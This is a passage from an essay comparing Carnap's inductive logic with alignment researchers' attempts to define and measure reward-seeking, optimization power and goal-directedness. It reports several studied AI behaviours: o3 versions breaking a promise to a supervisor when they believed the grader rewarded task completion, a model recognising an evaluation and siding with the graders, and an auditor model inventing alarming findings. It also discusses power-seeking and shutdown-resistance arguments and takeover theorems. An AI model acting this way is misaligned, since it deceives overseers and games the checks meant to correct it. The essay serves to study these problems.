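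Lakatos would presumably have disliked this too. He wrote that a "mere calculus of coherent beliefs" could matter only marginally to the central problem of the philosophy of science. Yet subjective Bayesianism, which fits that description fairly well, became the most popular theory of confirmation. Lakatos was right that Carnap's problem was getting smaller, but he underestimated how much people could do with the smaller problem.

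### Too early, too ambitious or tested on too few cases

The criticism that Carnap formalized too early applies well to the ambiguity in "confirmation" and partly to the problem of laws, but not to grue or Putnam's argument. People discovered those two problems with the help of exact theories, and waiting longer to formalize would not have removed them.

Silvestre thinks that Carnap was too ambitious because he tied inductive logic to the problem of justifying induction, which no one has solved satisfactorily since David Hume raised it in 1739. To separate good inductive arguments from fallacies, a logician needs some standard of rationality and has to explain why it is the right one. Silvestre would rather describe the inferences that a community accepts at a given time. But Carnap had already rejected the traditional task, writing in 1957 that a proof that induction must succeed was "neither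 possible nor needed".

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the project claimed too much by calling itself a "logic". Groves reports that Salmon argued in 1967 that past and future events are logically independent, so a logical relation cannot tell people what to expect. If logical independence meant that one event gave no support to another, seeing a blue bird would never make the next one more likely to be blue. Carnap had rejected the function that gives every state description equal weight because it has this consequence. Kemeny answered that an inductive logic need not include both Salmon's principle and learning from experience. This is a fair reply, but someone then has to choose between the two principles, and deductive logic allows either choice.

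The ambition that most damaged the project was Carnap's aim of finding one function, or at least one method per person, to cover every problem. De Finetti used much the same mathematics without this aim, and Carnap had given it up by 1971.

Testing on more real cases could have shown Carnap sooner that his aim was unrealistic. Glennan complains that Carnap's readers "have been cheated", because Carnap asked them to accept a general principle of learning from experience largely on the basis of examples where it is plausible, such as drawing from an urn. Four coin tosses have the same form as the urn example but suggest the opposite conclusion. Carnap did apply his methods to one active dispute in statistics, over unbiased estimates, but his formal languages could not express measurements, so his methods could not handle most scientific data.

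Carnap could have compared real cases such as an urn, a coin and a week of weather in 1945, since doing so takes no new mathematics. He might then have kept c\* for the urn and dropped his plan for a single universal method more than twenty years earlier than he did. He still could not have used these cases to determine whether 4/5 was the right number.

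## When alignment researchers should write formal definitions

Alignment researchers disagree about how much work on examples and real cases should come before a formal definition. Some advise putting off exact definitions of terms such as "goal" until the informal idea is clearer. Others think trying to write the definition is the best way to find out whether the idea is clear. In 2026 several groups instead measured one narrow behaviour in trained models without first defining the broader terms.

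### Reasons to wait

Adam Shimi came to alignment from theoretical computer science, and in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) he describes why early formalization is tempting. Informal arguments about a muddled concept tend to fail because a colleague finds a weak step or people turn out to mean different things by a word, which leaves the researcher with few results. Mathematics feels safer because a proof stays valid. So the researcher hurries to write down a formula and then studies its properties. Relieved to be doing mathematics again, the researcher can easily neglect to check whether the formula fits the concept it was meant to clarify. Shimi had done this with a definition of goal-directedness.

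Shimi suggests that researchers be most suspicious of a formula when they feel certain about it. They can also assume that a definition is wrong and look for where it fails, as Shimi did by searching for cases where a definition barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant told Shimi that he keeps his ideas vague until they settle into a final formal shape. While an idea is still vague, researchers can collect examples and counterexamples, as Carnap recommended for clarifying an explicandum. They can also build several toy models that contradict one another, which makes it obvious that they can't simply adopt one.

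Shimi also warns against judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. In his experience, graphs and basic probability are usually enough to clarify a concept, and an elegant model that loses a crucial detail is worse than a clumsy one that keeps it. He would probably be less willing than Carnap to give up similarity to the old concept for more theorems. Still, he calls formalization "an invaluable tool". He directs the warning at people with mathematical training, and he tells philosophers and social scientists to try more mathematics.

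John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked on a mathematical account of abstraction, proposes starting from applications. According to Shimi, he advises researchers to take one use for the concept, work out what it requires, and define the concept for that use only. They then do the same for other uses and try to unify the results. In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be Wentworth compares this to triangulating a point on a map and does not expect to succeed with fewer than three uses. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. Carnap could have used the urn, the coin and the weather as such test cases.

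### What a name can add to a theorem

A definition can also mislead through its name. Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) quotes an old memo about programmers who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The memo advised renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood anything. Turner thinks alignment researchers make the same mistake with words such as "reward", "agent", "power-seeking" and "optimal". "Reward", for example, suggests something that an AI system wants, but in training it is a number that determines how an algorithm changes the system. Turner admits that he fell for such words too and lost about 3,000 hours of work as a result.

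*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, has two of the words on the list in its title. Its theorems generalize a simple counting argument. Suppose a system starts at a fork, where going left leads to one particular end state and going right leaves a choice among three others. A reward function assigns a number to each end state, and the optimal policy is to go to the state with the highest number. Four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest number is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so going right, which keeps more options open, is optimal in three-quarters of them.

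In the paper, power roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals. A shut-down system usually has few options left, so the theorems seemed to support the worry that advanced AI systems would resist being shut down. In 2021 Shimi listed this work among the most interesting recent formal clarifications in alignment.

But the counting argument is about optimal policies. Developers don't pick a reward function at random, and training a neural network doesn't generally produce the optimal policy for the one they pick. The word "seek" suggests a motive, but a system in the example goes right only because the highest number is there. The count also depends on how finely the end states are divided. If the model of the environment distinguishes five versions of the end state on the left, going left is optimal for 5/8 of the assignments. Carnap's c\* had a similar weakness, since its values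 changed when a language gained new words. The theorems are still true, but someone who wants to know whether a trained model will resist shutdown needs a further argument that connects training to optimal policies.

Several people who replied to Turner thought the problem was bad arguments more than the words. One wrote that by "expectation" they mean a weighted average, and that they wouldn't want to have to prove each time that they don't mean the anticipation of some inner consciousness. They argued that if a word has led somebody to a wrong conclusion, it should be possible to replace the word and show where the reasoning fails. Another commenter tried this on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how AI systems might come to pursue reward. They thought the argument would hold up equally well with "reward" replaced by a neutral description of whatever reinforced the system's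 behaviour. Turner thought the argument did depend on the word.

Replacing the word is a good test, much like the one in the old memo. The counting argument passes because 18 is three-quarters of 24 whatever we call the right-hand branch. A prediction that trained models will seek power needs more evidence to pass.

### Reasons to write the definition early

People who favour early formalization share the worry that researchers can use a word fluently without understanding it. Their remedy is to try to write the concept down exactly. For example, someone who thinks they know what it means for a system to have a goal can try to write a program that detects goals. The program may have no other use, but its author will find gaps in their understanding wherever they don't know what to write. On this view, many definitions will look premature because people wrote them to check their understanding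 and never meant to keep them.

Luke Muehlhauser made a broader version of the argument in "From Philosophy to Math to Engineering", an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main example is causation, which philosophers had argued about informally until the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a usable mathematical treatment. Muehlhauser expected work on building safe AI to go through the same stages.

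Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, wrote that most of the field had lost hope of formalizing all of philosophy and then implementing the result. In the comments, Shimi gave three reasons for this doubt: the required mathematics might be impossible, there might not be time for it, and advanced AI would probably come from neural networks, which nobody writes down from scratch.

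Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the essay claimed only that researchers working on safe AI start with fuzzy puzzles and then try to move in a more formal direction, and that it had never proposed to formalize all of philosophy. He also thought that Pearl had cleared up a confusion about causation, which is more than "merely formalizing" the concept.

According to Bensinger, MIRI arrived at its abstract problems by trying to sketch how to align an advanced AI, and immediately running into trouble with self-reference and counterfactuals. Its researchers wanted to resolve these problems and return to the sketch. He thought that researchers who are confused about how decisions work are badly placed to find a good design for a safe AI, even though he didn't expect that design to look like a theory of decision-making. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether a computer could play chess at all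 is badly placed to design a good chess program.

Shimi answered that even Pearl's theory might not be the right one, since Garrabrant's later work at MIRI had questioned some of its assumptions. This seems to support formalizing at least as much as it counts against it. Pearl had stated his assumptions exactly enough for Garrabrant to say which ones were unwarranted, just as Carnap and Hempel had been exact enough for Goodman to criticize.

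By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on a good deal. Both wanted clear concepts and saw mathematics as a way to get them, and Bensinger conceded that MIRI had done "a terrible job" of explaining this. Shimi's remaining complaint was that many newcomers had concluded from MIRI's work that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute anything.

### Measuring one behaviour first

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency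 reward-seeking and defines it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

To measure it, the researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI changed those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If R is the share of outputs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

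$$\text{grader gap}=R(\text{grader for, users against})-R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the users, and near zero for one that ignores both.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The result was starker in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

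| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a formula that the researchers tried before the grader gap. It used documents about one authority at a time. They tested it on models they had trained to please a known party, so they knew the right answer, and it failed. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders had learned from the documents that EU law favours list comprehensions. It concluded that the leaders must want the law obeyed, and started using list comprehensions. The researchers then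 set two authorities against each other, which gave them the grader gap. On short Python tasks, the grader gap identified the right authority for all three models they had trained.

The researchers claim only to have measured reward-seeking on the kinds of task they tested. Five months later, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, since the two models were trained differently.

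Other researchers want to know why training makes a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures of training. They think the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people common ground for testing them. One such argument is that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because trying to please the grader works in every environment while narrower habits work only in some. *Physics of RL* derives this from a toy model in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very unlikely to begin with.

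A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\text{change in the average trait}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where z is how much of the trait an answer has, w is the factor by which training multiplies the frequency of that answer before the frequencies are rescaled to add up to 1, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance measures how far w and z rise and fall together. Suppose that half of a model's answers sound confident, and that these are more often correct. The grader checks only whether answers are correct, but training ends up multiplying the confident answers by 3 and the others by 1. The covariance is 1/2 and the average of w is 2, so the share of confident answers rises by 1/4, from 1/2 to 3/4, although nobody rewarded confidence.

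The paper's first experiment used a very simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Rewards depended on the quality of a response, and the researchers invented a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

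Anyone using the equation has to supply a score for the trait, and the arithmetic works even if the score is a bad one. If a researcher wants to track deception but the score actually measures confident phrasing, the equation will correctly describe the spread of confident phrasing. Carnap's theorems had the same limitation, since they were true whether or not his function measured evidential support.

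### Where the views part

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes exact definitions. Højmark and colleagues needed a formula before they could run their experiment, and Shimi expects the best informal work to end in one. Researchers disagree more about what should make someone give up a definition. Shimi and Wentworth would give one up if it fit poorly with examples or with what people use the concept for. People who formalize early look for gaps and contradictions that appear as they write the definition down. Højmark and colleagues looked for a wrong answer about a model whose aims they already knew.

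Each of these can miss a problem that another would catch. A definition can be free of contradictions and still describe the wrong thing, which is what Shimi fears. A list of examples and uses might not have exposed the problem with the first formula for reward-seeking, because the formula looked reasonable until a model drew an unexpected inference about EU law. And a measurement can work well even when the category it measures has the wrong boundaries. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have drawn the boundaries of reward-seeking with too little care, and that some neighbouring motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

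Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the current vocabulary for describing language models is holding back alignment science. He proposes describing a model by the computations inside it that influence its actions, because training strengthens or weakens these. He judges a vocabulary by how useful it is for understanding, predicting and aligning models, much as Carnap judged an explicatum.

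### How far Carnap's case carries over

The comparison with Carnap is an analogy. Neither Shimi's warning about formalization nor the post by Højmark and colleagues mentions him. Solomonoff cited Carnap but was not trying to define goals or reward-seeking.

For some of their results, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate into log-odds, which become infinite if a behaviour appears in every output or in none. To prevent this, they use Laplace's rule of succession, which matches Carnap's c\* for a single predicate. If all of 300 outputs show the behaviour, the rule gives 301/302 instead of 1. This corresponds to λ = 2 in Carnap's system. He also recommended λ = 1, which would give 300.5/301. The log-odds are about 5.7 with λ = 2 and 6.4 with λ = 1, and the experiment can't determine which is right. The choice matters little for the conclusion that the late version of o3 follows the grader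 more than the early one, because the honesty test shows the difference in plain percentages.

Alignment researchers have a great advantage over Carnap because they can test a definition on a running system. They can train a model to have some property and then check whether the definition detects it. Carnap could not do anything similar, because nobody can construct a body of evidence known to support a hypothesis to degree 4/5. He could only test his definitions against people's judgments about particular cases, which were too coarse to determine a number.

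The tests on models are fairly coarse too. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The measure ranked the two models correctly, but that doesn't show that 86 is the right number. A more serious doubt is whether a model deliberately trained to please a grader resembles one that developed the tendency without such training. Two models that respond alike in a test may do so for different reasons, like Glennan's urn and coin.

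Observing running systems also can't settle every question about meaning. Some models might value a grader's approval for its own sake, while others might pursue it for a further purpose, such as avoiding being modified. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, and they state this ambiguity at the outset, as Carnap did not with "confirms". The two kinds of model may behave identically while a grader is present, but once it is gone, the second kind has no reason left to behave well, and it is hard to say what the first kind would do. Someone who needs to predict what a model will do without supervision will have to distinguish the two.

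In another respect alignment researchers are worse off than Carnap, because a model can change its behaviour in response to a test, while the colour of birds doesn't depend on anyone's confirmation function. The full paper on reward-seeking describes a model that recognized a choice between users and a grader as a test, and reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. This is one reason the researchers put the false beliefs into training documents instead of just stating them in the prompt.

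Using a measure as a training target creates a similar problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for whether it found a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and they had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. Both original scores may well have been sensible descriptions of an auditor's work, but they became unreliable once training pushed the auditor to raise them.

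The right time to write a definition depends partly on how people will use it. If a researcher only wants to check their own understanding, a bad definition wastes an afternoon, and there is little reason to wait. If a developer will train models against the definition or use it to decide whether a model is safe to release, it must be hard to satisfy without having the property it is meant to capture. For instance, training models to have a small grader gap might produce models that no longer seek reward, or models that have merely learned to produce small gaps. A second measure not used in training would help distinguish the two.

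Alignment researchers also have less time than Carnap, who worked on inductive logic for 28 years without finishing. Bensinger reported in 2021 that MIRI had moved some of its effort away from the foundations of agency, mainly because it had come to think there might not be enough time to finish that work. Having less time is a reason to work with rough definitions now, but it also makes it harder to discover in time that one is wrong. Popper's objection came four years after Carnap's book, and the delay harmed nobody, but a developer that relied on a faulty safety test for four years would release many models in that period.

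## Optimization power as a test case

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on the idea of optimization. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who worry about an AI takeover may identify intelligence with optimization, the ability to bring about some target state of the world. They fear that a strong optimizer with a badly chosen target would do great harm. Such arguments would be easier to check if there were a way to measure an optimizer's strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

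### Yudkowsky's measure

The user lists all the outcomes that could have happened, ranks them from worst to best, and gives each a weight so that the weights add up to 1. F is the total weight of the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, including that one. The optimization power, in bits, is

$$OP=-\log_2 F$$

Suppose a panel has ten switches, so there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible settings. Someone wants as many switches on as possible, and a robot turns on all ten. If every setting has the same weight, the robot has reached the best of 1,024 outcomes and scores 10 bits. If it had left one switch off, eleven settings would have been at least as good, and it would have scored about 6.5 bits.

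Yudkowsky reads the score as a measure of how surprising such a good result would be if nothing were optimizing, so a high score is evidence of an optimizer. But as one commenter pointed out, if any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

Yudkowsky did not expect people to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He called the measure a "gold standard", a term Solomonoff had used for his universal prior.

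### What the user has to supply

The robot's score depends on which outcomes the user distinguishes, how the user weights them, and whose ranking the user adopts. In every row of this table, the robot has turned on all ten switches:

| How the user describes the panel | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 settings weigh the same, and more switches on is better | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
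| The user sees only the first two switches, so there are four equally weighted classes | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Each number of switches on, from 0 to 10, has the same weight | 1/11 | about 3.5 bits |
| Springs turn each switch on 90% of the time without the robot | about 0.35 | about 1.5 bits |
| Fewer switches on is better | 1 | 0 bits |

The third row uses the weights that c\* gives to structure descriptions. The fourth row follows *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which replaces counting with a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the system does not act.

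The preference ranking causes trouble if people can infer it from the result. Suppose somebody divides a beach into 1,024 equal squares and finds a rock in one of them. If they decide that the rock prefers that square, it scores 10 bits for lying there. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string, which some mind might have wanted. He answered that attributing a preference to something is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole description of what happens. Naming the rock's preferred square takes 10 bits, and so does reporting where the rock is, so the preference shortens nothing. Changing the description language is unlikely to help, because a shorter name for the square shortens both descriptions. In less extreme cases, though, the language can determine whether "it wants this" is shorter than a mechanical explanation.

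The dependence on description resembles Carnap's problem with basic predicates, where an unused word could change a prediction. If people weight all outcomes equally, they can raise the robot's score to about 11 bits by counting every setting except the best as two outcomes. But with a fixed default distribution, irrelevant detail doesn't change the score. Suppose the panel has an eleventh switch that nobody cares about and is on half the time. Two of the 2,048 settings now have the first ten switches on, so the robot still scores 10 bits.

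The comparison with Carnap also fails in another way. Two people who rank the switch settings differently are asking different questions, so both scores can be right, whereas people who got different degrees of confirmation were giving rival answers to the same question. Somebody could even estimate the default weights empirically, by leaving the springs alone a thousand times and counting the results, but nobody could test the initial weights in c\* this way.

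A default is harder to find when the optimizer is part of what one knows about the world. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimization power, he might compare the result with turning at random at every junction. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* quotes Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who finds this baseline artificial. To use it, Yudkowsky would have to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport but keep everything else he knows. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", and so could not be used to find agents in the first place. Carnap's restriction on "grue" had a similar weakness.

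### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes a family of definitions that he said included Yudkowsky's. On these definitions, a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is much more of it than if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle holds far more water with its cap than without it, so the cap would count as an optimizer. But Filan thinks the cap is only a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay in.

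Filan conceded that the cap does not defeat Yudkowsky's version, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions optimization. He therefore added a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe. He could not earn money without it, and it is difficult to imagine a different liver that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

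Filan later found a case of the opposite error. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so under these definitions he is not optimizing to win.

Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. He worried that a neural network trained to get high reward might itself search for actions that do well by a different standard, one that matched the reward only during training. A developer would want to discover this by inspecting the network before running it, which isn't possible with a definition that only measures results. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition of the internal kind.

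### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint took a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way. One example is a computer finding the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

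This excludes the bottle cap, since a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. It excludes the rock for the same reason. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts, but only weakly, because a barrier would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint treats the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree.

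Flint rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimizing when a person earns money. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and he thinks the question is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids a silly answer, but it may disappoint a developer who wants to know about one particular network. Flint says that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, separate fairly cleanly into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on, while others, such as a growing tree, do not.

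Flint's account needs neither a preference ranking nor an imaginary world without the optimizer. Anyone applying it still has to choose which disturbances to consider and how long to watch, since every optimizing system eventually breaks down. They also need a way to compare the size of the set of configurations the system can start from with the size of the set it tends towards. The universe, for example, tends towards disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so Flint calls it an extremely weak optimizing system at most.

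### Later measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) shows where this goes wrong. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3. Another gives an even chance of the outcomes worth 0 and 4, so it is worth only 2 on average, but its average score is higher, at 0.79 bits against 0.58.

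The post then lists six formal requirements for a measure that does take these values into account. For instance, an action that leaves the average value unchanged should score zero, and changing the units of value should make no difference. Any measure that meets all six is just the average value on some chosen scale. The post treats this as evidence against the hope that optimization would have a theory of its own, as information has had since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s.

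Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops one of the requirements. He measures how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, then takes the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good on average. A system therefore gets no credit for disturbance that did not help. But under the post's formula, raising a switch's chance of being on from 50% to 90% scores about 0.74 bits, while raising it to 100% scores infinitely many bits, compared with 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

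A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how hard a result was to reach. Imagine two buttons side by side, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ enormously. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a partial remedy by averaging over environments. If $S_e(\pi)$ is the probability that system π reaches its goal in environment e, its capability is

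$$A(\pi;\mu)=E_{e\sim\mu}\left[S_e(\pi)\right]$$

where μ says how much each environment counts. Somebody who merely happened to be standing beside the right button would do badly elsewhere. The goal is openly a parameter, which physics alone cannot supply. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to make intelligence physically measurable, but its metrics also depend on a chosen scale and boundary.

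Other recent work defines optimization in order to prove theorems about risk. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) represent optimizing power with a number k. At k = 0, the probabilities of the outcomes don't change. Raising k never lowers the average value of the target, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes close to the best.

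In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose all four settings start equally likely, and optimization multiplies each one's probability by $e^{k\times\text{value}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to about 70% at k = 10 and over 99.99% at k = 100. More generally, if people consider no outcome perfect, an agent that disagrees with them about a single outcome can be catastrophic in the limit.

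The number k has no common unit across optimizers. The definition also allows an optimizer that goes straight to the best outcome at any k above zero, so k = 1 can mean mild pressure in one optimizer and total control in another. The theorems avoid this problem because they concern only the limit.

### What the measures have predicted

The best evidence that such a measure can predict anything comes from work on language models. Developers often train a reward model to imitate people's preferences, then push a language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. They measure how far they have pushed it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

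$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the new model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the original model. If the new model always gives an answer that the original gave once in 1,024 times, the divergence is 10 bits. It would be 10 bits even if that answer were terrible, because KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, and somebody has to specify separately what counts as better. This approach avoids Demski's problem because the original model supplies the default distribution, and anyone with access to the model can sample from it.

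A simple way to optimize is to draw N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that the divergence is then at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8.6 bits for 1,024 answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a pattern that Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023. As the divergence K grows, the true reward first rises roughly as √K and later declines, because high scores increasingly come from the reward model's mistakes.

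Aouad and colleagues asked how this depends on M, the number of comparisons between answers that developers use to train the reward model. In a simplified model, they proved that the true reward can improve by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, then, extra pressure cannot help without more data. They tested this with a large model standing in for human judges, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the best achievable reward fitted a curve based on √log M very closely (R² = 0.992). A curve based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while one based on M itself did much worse (0.571).

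This is a successful but limited prediction. The researchers selected among a fixed model's answers rather than training the model further. The same divergence can also mean different things with different methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning uses much more of it than picking the best of N answers does. The researchers could also see where the true reward peaked only because they had a stand-in for it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful for general-purpose AI, so developers need to limit it. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how such a limit should grow with the data, but a developer would still have to estimate p.

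None of these measures has settled the argument about takeover. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that in their model a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy for the true reward contains an astronomical amount of information. If its capabilities are constrained enough, the agent can do better than the status quo. Someone can accept the theorem but remain unconvinced about takeover because they doubt that trained systems resemble such an agent. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, they would want to assume that training favours simple functions, but each function's probability would then depend on the choice of universal computer, as in Solomonoff's theory.

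### Measuring against a stated ranking

Alex Altair, who has tried to define optimization himself, defends Yudkowsky's formula as a measure of optimization rather than a definition of it. He notes that objects have lengths, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. He would define optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and use the formula to measure how far it has moved. A critic objected that someone who wrote an algorithm and knew where it would end up would have to stop calling it an optimizer. Altair replied that the formula measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, whatever the user believes.

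Biochemists already use a similar quantity without much trouble. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* describes functional information, the number of bits needed to reach a specified degree of some function, such as how much an enzyme speeds up a reaction. The number depends on the function chosen, but it is still useful because the biochemist says which function it refers to.

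This is a good defence of the measure for comparing systems on the same task. If one robot turns on all ten switches and another turns on nine, their scores of 10 and 6.5 bits show how much rarer the first result would be by chance. It does not support saying only that an AI system has 300 bits of optimization power, because a score is incomplete without the outcomes, their weights and the ranking, just as one of Carnap's probabilities is incomplete without its evidence.

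## Goal-directedness as a test case

Measures of optimization power require somebody to supply a ranking of outcomes. People who worry about advanced AI often ask the more basic question of whether a system is pursuing a goal at all and, if so, which one. Many of their arguments assume that it is pursuing one. For instance, a system with almost any goal seems to have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

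In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and alignment researchers had written about goal-directedness. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out that one obvious exact definition excludes nothing. Under that definition, a system is goal-directed if it maximizes some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Whatever a system does, somebody can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else, so even a robot that only twitches counts as goal-directed.

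The reviewers drew five tests for a definition of goal-directedness from the literature. The definition should restrict what counts as a goal. A more goal-directed system should also adapt better when its surroundings change, look further ahead, and pursue its goal more efficiently, and its goal should better explain its behaviour. The reviewers did not require much success, since a weak chess player is also trying to win.

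One commenter doubted that collecting other people's intuitions was the right way to start. The commenter preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and to conclude that the arguments are wrong if no such definition exists. This is close to Carnap's view that an explicatum should serve a stated purpose. Shimi replied that proving that no definition works would be extremely hard, and preferred to formalize the cluster of ideas people already had and then see whether the arguments held up.

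### Shimi's definitions

Shimi had already tried one formula in *Focus* (2020). To account for the weak chess player, it considers every policy that reinforcement learning could produce by rewarding a given goal, with varying amounts of computing power. A system's focus on the goal is how close its own policy comes to one of these. The program AlphaGo can therefore count as trying to win at Go, even though a later program beat it.

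Readers soon found problems. Collman noted that a system that only fetches bananas would count as fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shah imagined someone who wants sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every situation would already know to avoid the fruit, so the formula would penalize a sensible experiment. Alex Flint doubted that anyone could define a distance between policies that matched how similarly they behave.

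Shimi's next attempt gave each possible goal four numbers between 0 and 1: how complex the goal was, how often the system reached it across many environments, how directly it got there, and how well the goal explained its actions. For the last of these, Shimi compared the value of the action taken with the value of the best one, using the average of

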